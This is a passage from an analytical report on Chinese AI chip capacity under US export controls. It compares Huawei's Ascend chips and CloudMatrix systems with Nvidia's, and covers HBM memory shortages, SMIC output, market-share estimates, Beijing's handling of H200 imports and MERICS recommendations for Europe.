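Citing the CSIS report, Chang and colleagues say that DeepSeek considered the 910C inadequate for training. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, published shortly afterwards, gives more detail. Citing the Financial Times, it says that Chinese regulators encouraged DeepSeek to move to Ascend after the company released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek then tried to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's chips, but it could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the engineers had more success with inference (running a trained model).

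Inference is easier for Huawei than training because it usually needs far fewer chips at once, and a crash interrupts some users' requests without endangering weeks of work. ByteDance and Tencent also planned to use Huawei chips for inference and Nvidia chips for training.

The DeepSeek story rests on unnamed sources and does not prove that training on Ascend is impossible. In January 2024 iFlytek presented Spark 3.5, reportedly the first large language model that a company had trained entirely on Chinese hardware. Huawei has also trained models on Ascend, but its disclosed runs used only several thousand chips. Blablová and Rahman conclude that training on Chinese chips is possible but considerably more expensive.

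### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei compensates for weak individual chips mainly by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system, which Patel and colleagues analysed in April 2025, links 384 of the 910C chips, each able to communicate directly with all the others. Nvidia's comparable system, the GB200 NVL72, has 72 Blackwell chips. The figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, except compute per watt, which is calculated from them. One petaflop is 1,000 teraflops.

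| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 times |
| Peak speed per chip (16-bit) | 780 teraflops | 2,500 teraflops | 0.3 times |
| Total compute (16-bit) | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops | 1.7 times |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 times |
| Compute per watt | 0.54 teraflops | 1.24 teraflops | 0.4 times |

Huawei's system has two-thirds more compute than Nvidia's but uses almost four times as much power. Patel and colleagues give slightly higher figures of 4.1 times the power overall and 2.5 times as much per calculation. Huawei's system also takes up 16 racks, compared with one for Nvidia's, and needs 6,912 optical transceivers to carry data between chips. Nvidia announced a similar optical system for 256 chips in 2022 but never put it into production, because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

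The extra electricity is affordable. Nvidia's hardware would need about 242 kW to supply the same 300 petaflops, 317 kW less than Huawei's. Tom's Hardware reports that electricity cost $56 per megawatt-hour in some Chinese regions in 2025. At that price, the extra power would cost about $156,000 for a year of running at full power, or roughly $400 per chip, whereas a single 910B, with half the silicon of a 910C, cost around $16,000. China can also supply the power. Patel and colleagues write that since 2011 it has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid.

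The amount of silicon Huawei needs is a more serious problem than the electricity. To match one Nvidia system in total compute, Huawei needs about 230 of its 910C chips, which contain 460 large dies, compared with 144 in the Nvidia system. Cheap electricity doesn't reduce the number of dies Huawei needs, and SMIC struggles to make them.

The comparison also depends on numerical precision. Developers can run many models with less precise numbers, which are faster to process. According to heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*, Nvidia's system reaches 1,440 petaflops with 4-bit numbers, eight times its 16-bit figure. Huawei's lead in the table therefore applies to 16-bit work and may not carry over to inference.

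### The Ascend chips of 2026

Huawei's current generation, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor dies but different memory, each suited to one stage of inference. The 950PR is for reading the user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation. The 950DT has 2.5 times the memory bandwidth and is better at writing the answer, when the chip has to fetch the model's data from memory repeatedly.

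Huawei's 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the 910C. Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, thinks the likely reason is yield, since a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect and Huawei now depends more on SMIC. The 950 is therefore better suited to Chinese factories, but with 8-bit numbers the 950DT has only about half the speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. With 4-bit numbers, Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950.

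The next chip, the 960DT, is due in the first quarter of 2027. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) puts a system of 4,096 chips at up to 8,000 petaflops of 8-bit compute. That is just under 2 petaflops per chip, about the same as Nvidia's H100, which will be nearly five years old by early 2027.

Huawei's systems have grown much faster than its chips. Huawei planned to ship a version of its 950 SuperPoD system with up to 8,192 chips in late 2026. Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei is most competitive, but warns against comparing 8,192 chips directly with the 72 in Nvidia's rack. Every chip in Nvidia's rack can send data to any other at full speed. Huawei can't do this for thousands of chips, so it arranges them in racks of 64 and groups of 1,024. Data travelling between distant chips passes through shared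 links, which can become congested. Performance then depends on how well the software keeps related work on nearby chips, and Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how often it succeeds.

Epoch AI still puts Huawei's CANN software years behind Nvidia's CUDA. It thinks Huawei could catch up, because the shortage of Nvidia chips pushes Chinese developers onto Ascend, where they find faults that Huawei can then fix. Huawei may also be moving closer to Moore Threads' approach. According to a Wccftech headline, the 950PR has succeeded with Chinese customers because of "CANN Next", software that imitates CUDA. A headline is thin evidence, but easier switching would remove one of the main objections that Chang and colleagues raised.

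Customers' choices have changed less. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models, but still trains them largely on Nvidia hardware. Huawei's cloud business opened an Ascend 950 computing service to overseas customers on November 30, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

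## How much AI compute can China produce under the controls?

Huawei can make up for weak chips by connecting more of them, but only if it can get enough. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's output will have less than 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's. The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) now limits production most, whereas MERICS put more weight on SMIC's capacity to make the processors.

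### Processors from SMIC and TSMC

In July 2025 Chang and colleagues argued that all Chinese chip designers compete for the same limited 7 nm capacity at SMIC, and for HBM and advanced packaging. Even with a better chip, Cambricon can sell more only if SMIC expands or another designer gets less capacity. They expected Huawei, as leader of the national team, to get the most capacity and other designers to look for niches. Their figure for Huawei's share, up to 70 percent, does not appear in the 2024 brief they cite.

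The TSMC dies found in Huawei's chips were another reason to doubt how much SMIC could make. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that there were more than 2.9 million of these dies. They also estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and expected it to ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 two-die 910Cs. Those chips contain at most about 2.2 million dies, so TSMC's dies could have supplied all of them even if packaging ruined a fifth of the dies. Huawei's shipments up to 2025 are therefore poor evidence of what SMIC could make, and MERICS was right to be cautious.

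Patel and colleagues nevertheless expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025. They estimate its capacity for 7 nm and newer chips at 45,000 wafers a month then, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They also write that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions" of Ascend dies a month, which can't be right, because a wafer holds only about 80. But their conclusion holds even with very poor yields. If only 16 dies per wafer work, as a source told CSIS about the 910B, 20,000 wafers a month would still be enough for 1.9 million 910Cs a year, far more than Huawei can get HBM for.

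### The memory shortage

According to Patel and colleagues, China obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at about eight stacks per chip. Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million of the stacks. It shipped 7 million in the month between when the US announced controls on HBM in December 2024 and when it enforced them.

Once that stockpile is gone, Huawei depends mainly on CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, the working memory that manufacturers stack to make HBM. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 of Huawei's 910C chips at eight stacks per chip. They give a range of 250,000 to 300,000, but the upper end would require fewer than seven stacks per chip. They thought Huawei could have made more than 5 million chips with unlimited HBM.

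Chang and colleagues wrote that Huawei was developing its own HBM with the "memory chipmaker" Tongfu, but Tongfu is a packaging company. It can help stack memory chips, but CXMT or another manufacturer has to make them first.

Huawei has found ways to make far more than 300,000 chips in 2026. Epoch AI estimates its production this way:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
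| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16 percent of these chips use Chinese HBM. Half use slower memory, which Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for running leading models at scale. Huawei reduced the effect of the slower memory by reserving the 950PR for reading prompts. The smuggling figures are very uncertain because Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

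Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output of computing power could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028, even though CXMT is expected to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output is almost 200 times as large. By 2028 Nvidia's lead in memory shrinks to 11 times, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so its output is still about 100 times as large.

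Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, China makes 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100s a year, or 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

### How many chips do Chinese companies sell?

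Chang and colleagues write that Nvidia sold more than 1 million H20 chips in China in 2024 and Huawei sold only 200,000 AI chips. They cite a Reuters article from May 24, 2024, so it could at most have contained a forecast for the full year. The Huawei figure is probably too low, since Patel and colleagues' estimate is two and a half times as high. Nvidia did sell many H20s that year, and Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) puts the number in the hundreds of thousands, worth $12 billion to $15 billion.

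The market research firm IDC has a better count for 2025. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* gives a total of about 4 million AI cards shipped in China. According to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*, Nvidia shipped 2.2 million of them (55 percent), its US rival AMD 160,000 (4 percent) and Chinese companies 1.65 million (41 percent). Huawei shipped 812,000, very close to Patel and colleagues' forecast. The US Commerce Department had said in June 2025 that China would make only 200,000 AI chips that year.

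The count supports MERICS's claim that Nvidia still led the market, but Nvidia's lead over Huawei was less than three to one, compared with more than five to one in the MERICS figures for 2024. Other Chinese companies together shipped about 838,000 cards, slightly more than Huawei. Chang and colleagues had thought these companies unlikely to become real competitors. That now looks too pessimistic for the group as a whole, although the largest, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, shipped only 265,000.

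### Why China's two shares move in opposite directions

Chinese chipmakers can gain a larger share of their home market while their share of world compute falls. Their share at home depends partly on how many foreign chips enter the country. If they doubled their 2025 shipments to 3.3 million cards while imports fell from about 2.4 million to 370,000, their market share would rise from 41 to 90 percent, but Chinese customers would get fewer cards in total. The chipmakers' share of world compute depends instead on how fast Nvidia and others grow and how powerful each chip is.

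TrendForce (2026) expects domestic products to take nearly 90 percent of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. DIGITIMES expects Chinese companies to ship 2.12 million high-end data-centre chips that year, 136 percent more than in 2025, but puts their share of the world market at only about 13 percent. Their share of the world's computing power would be even smaller, because their chips are weaker.

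*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), projected that the total computing power of Huawei's output would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. This is his most generous scenario, in which Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. In his median scenario, which starts from 400,000 chips, the figure begins below 3 percent and falls to 1 percent.

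The generous scenario was right for 2025, according to IDC's count. For 2026, Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips falls midway between McGuire's two scenarios. Huawei's share falls by more than half even in the generous scenario, where it makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025. Nvidia also makes more chips each year, and McGuire expects its best chips to be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by late 2027, up from five times in 2025.

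### Beijing's orders to buy Chinese chips

The Chinese government has chosen to rely on this limited supply. In December 2025, Chang described in MERICS's *Domestic substitution in AI chips* how Beijing had begun to direct companies systematically towards domestic hardware. It offered data centres energy subsidies to use Chinese chips, which consume more electricity, and wanted Chinese suppliers to meet the demand for Nvidia's H20. Chang called this a "giant bet", since Chinese AI developers could fall behind if the domestic chips proved too weak. Expected production was only a fraction of demand, and Huawei's large clusters would use up chips quickly. She also noted that Chinese memory makers were considering replacing HBM with large quantities of ordinary DDR5 memory, much as Huawei did with the 950PR.

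In March 2026, Chang wrote in MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* that the government had allowed Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to order about 400,000 Nvidia H200 chips. She called this a "reality check" for China's chip ambitions, because the country's top AI companies still needed Nvidia to keep pace.

Most of those chips did not arrive. Brookings reports that Nvidia had sold no H200s to Chinese companies by mid-May. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible in July. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. The US licences were thought to allow each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

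AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that by early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so the stockpile has about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

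On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips there in the quarter to October 25. Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent.

Chang was right that Chinese companies wanted the H200, but Beijing prioritized self-reliance over their needs more than her comment suggested. McGuire had said that China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. That seems less likely now that Beijing has also restricted the H200, which is six times as powerful. Brookings offers several other explanations. One is distrust of the US, which had approved the H20, blocked it and approved it again within a few months,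 and could do the same with any chip that Chinese developers came to rely on. Another is that Beijing accepts worse products for a while to build up a domestic industry, as it did when it kept Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic payments market for years while its own network, UnionPay, improved.

The UnionPay comparison is limited because UnionPay did not need foreign lithography machines or memory. Brookings also concluded in June that US companies had "exactly zero" of China's AI chip market and no prospect of regaining their old position. Nvidia's autumn sales disprove the claim of zero share, though they were small compared with its former business.

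### Do the controls hold China back?

McGuire argues that China equals or surpasses the US in data, talent, algorithms and electricity, and lags only in chips, because the controls keep SMIC at 7 nm. He warned that exports of 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own chipmakers could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. Beijing has so far prevented imports on that scale.

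CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, which covers events up to March 2025, argues that the controls set China back only briefly and pushed it into an all-out effort to replace foreign technology. Its examples include Huawei's Pura 70 phones, with 33 Chinese components and only 5 foreign ones, and China's rise from almost nothing to 5 percent of the world memory chip market in five years. Chinese researchers also publish twice as many papers on chip design and production as American researchers do. US companies lose Chinese revenue that would help pay for their research. CSIS thinks controls can work for chip-making machines because they are large and hard to install and maintain, whereas chips are small and easy to smuggle.

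The two sides mostly measure different things. McGuire counts computing power, and the evidence on that measure strongly supports him, at least until 2028. CSIS looks at whether China is building an industry that could do without the US, and the growth in domestic sales fits its account. But several of its examples are phones, ordinary memory and laboratory results, which don't show that China can mass-produce advanced AI chips.

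Restrictions on Nvidia's chips give Huawei customers it might not otherwise have, while restrictions on HBM and machinery limit how many of those customers it can supply. Patel and colleagues point out that in recent trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not those on lithography tools or access to TSMC, which is good evidence that the HBM controls hurt China most at the time.

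For MERICS, Chang and colleagues write that US, Japanese and Dutch equipment controls severely constrain Chinese manufacturing, but that US policy has also strengthened Beijing's belief that it must not depend on foreign technology. Hmaidi argued in May 2024 that gradual restrictions help China work around them, and later events, such as Samsung's last-minute shipments of HBM, have supported this. Similarly, Patel and colleagues write that Japan and the Netherlands often follow new US rules six months late or not at all, so Chinese companies can order years' worth of equipment in the meantime.

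### Fewer chips, smaller models

Scarce compute has also changed what Chinese developers build. Chang and colleagues describe how DeepSeek combined known techniques to reduce the computing power its models need. One is mixture-of-experts, in which only part of a model processes each piece of text. DeepSeek reported using only 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for training, though others believe it had access to many more.

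Some companies stopped competing to build large models. The start-up 01.AI stopped training new ones and now sells services based on DeepSeek's models, while Baichuan moved into medical AI. The government encourages such changes through its "AI+" initiative, which promotes AI in manufacturing, medicine and other sectors. Chang and colleagues think a few open models with many applications built on them could suit China's strengths and reduce its need for hardware.

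That is true of training, but popular applications also need many chips to serve their users. Chang and colleagues cite a February 2025 test of 18 Chinese platforms that offered DeepSeek's R1 model. Many responses were slow, cut off or missing, and the best results came from two US companies, Perplexity and Together AI. The field also did not shrink to a handful of developers. In June 2026 Brookings still listed eight notable Chinese companies with their own models, and all eight would like more US chips.

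China also wastes some of the compute it has. Chang and colleagues report that up to 80 percent of newly built computing resources were unused, after local governments and companies rushed to invest. Using these data centres better would give China more compute, but idle machines spread across many sites can't easily replace one large cluster for training.

### MERICS's advice to Europe

Chang and colleagues advise Europe against copying China's attempt to make everything itself. China accepts a lot of waste to reach strategic goals, and has still struggled for years to make competitive AI chips. They recommend that Europe build on its existing strengths in chip supply chains and use its industrial data for smaller, specialised models. They think Europe most urgently needs data infrastructure, so that its companies can adopt European AI. They warn that dependence on US hardware could expose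 Europe to shortages or coercion. Huawei's chips are a doubtful alternative, because using them may create security risks or breach US export controls.

In June 2026, Hmaidi also warned in MERICS's *China is poised to gain as global memory makers pivot* that US and South Korean manufacturers are moving production from ordinary memory to profitable memory for AI. This leaves room for CXMT and for YMTC, China's main maker of flash storage. Europe produces no ordinary memory, but its car and machinery makers need large amounts of it. CXMT had 5 percent of the world DRAM market in 2025, and YMTC expects to more than double its capacity by 2027.

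Ang (2026), in *CXMT's blockbuster IPO will test whether China's memory makers are ready*, found that experts disagree on whether the rise in CXMT's share price reflects a temporary shortage or a lasting shift towards Chinese suppliers. High prices for ordinary memory may tempt CXMT to convert fewer production lines to HBM, which would hurt Huawei. Hmaidi advises European companies to stockpile memory chips and keep Western ones certified for their products, even where Chinese ones are cheaper. She also wants the EU to extend its Chips Act, which focuses on processors and power chips, to memory.
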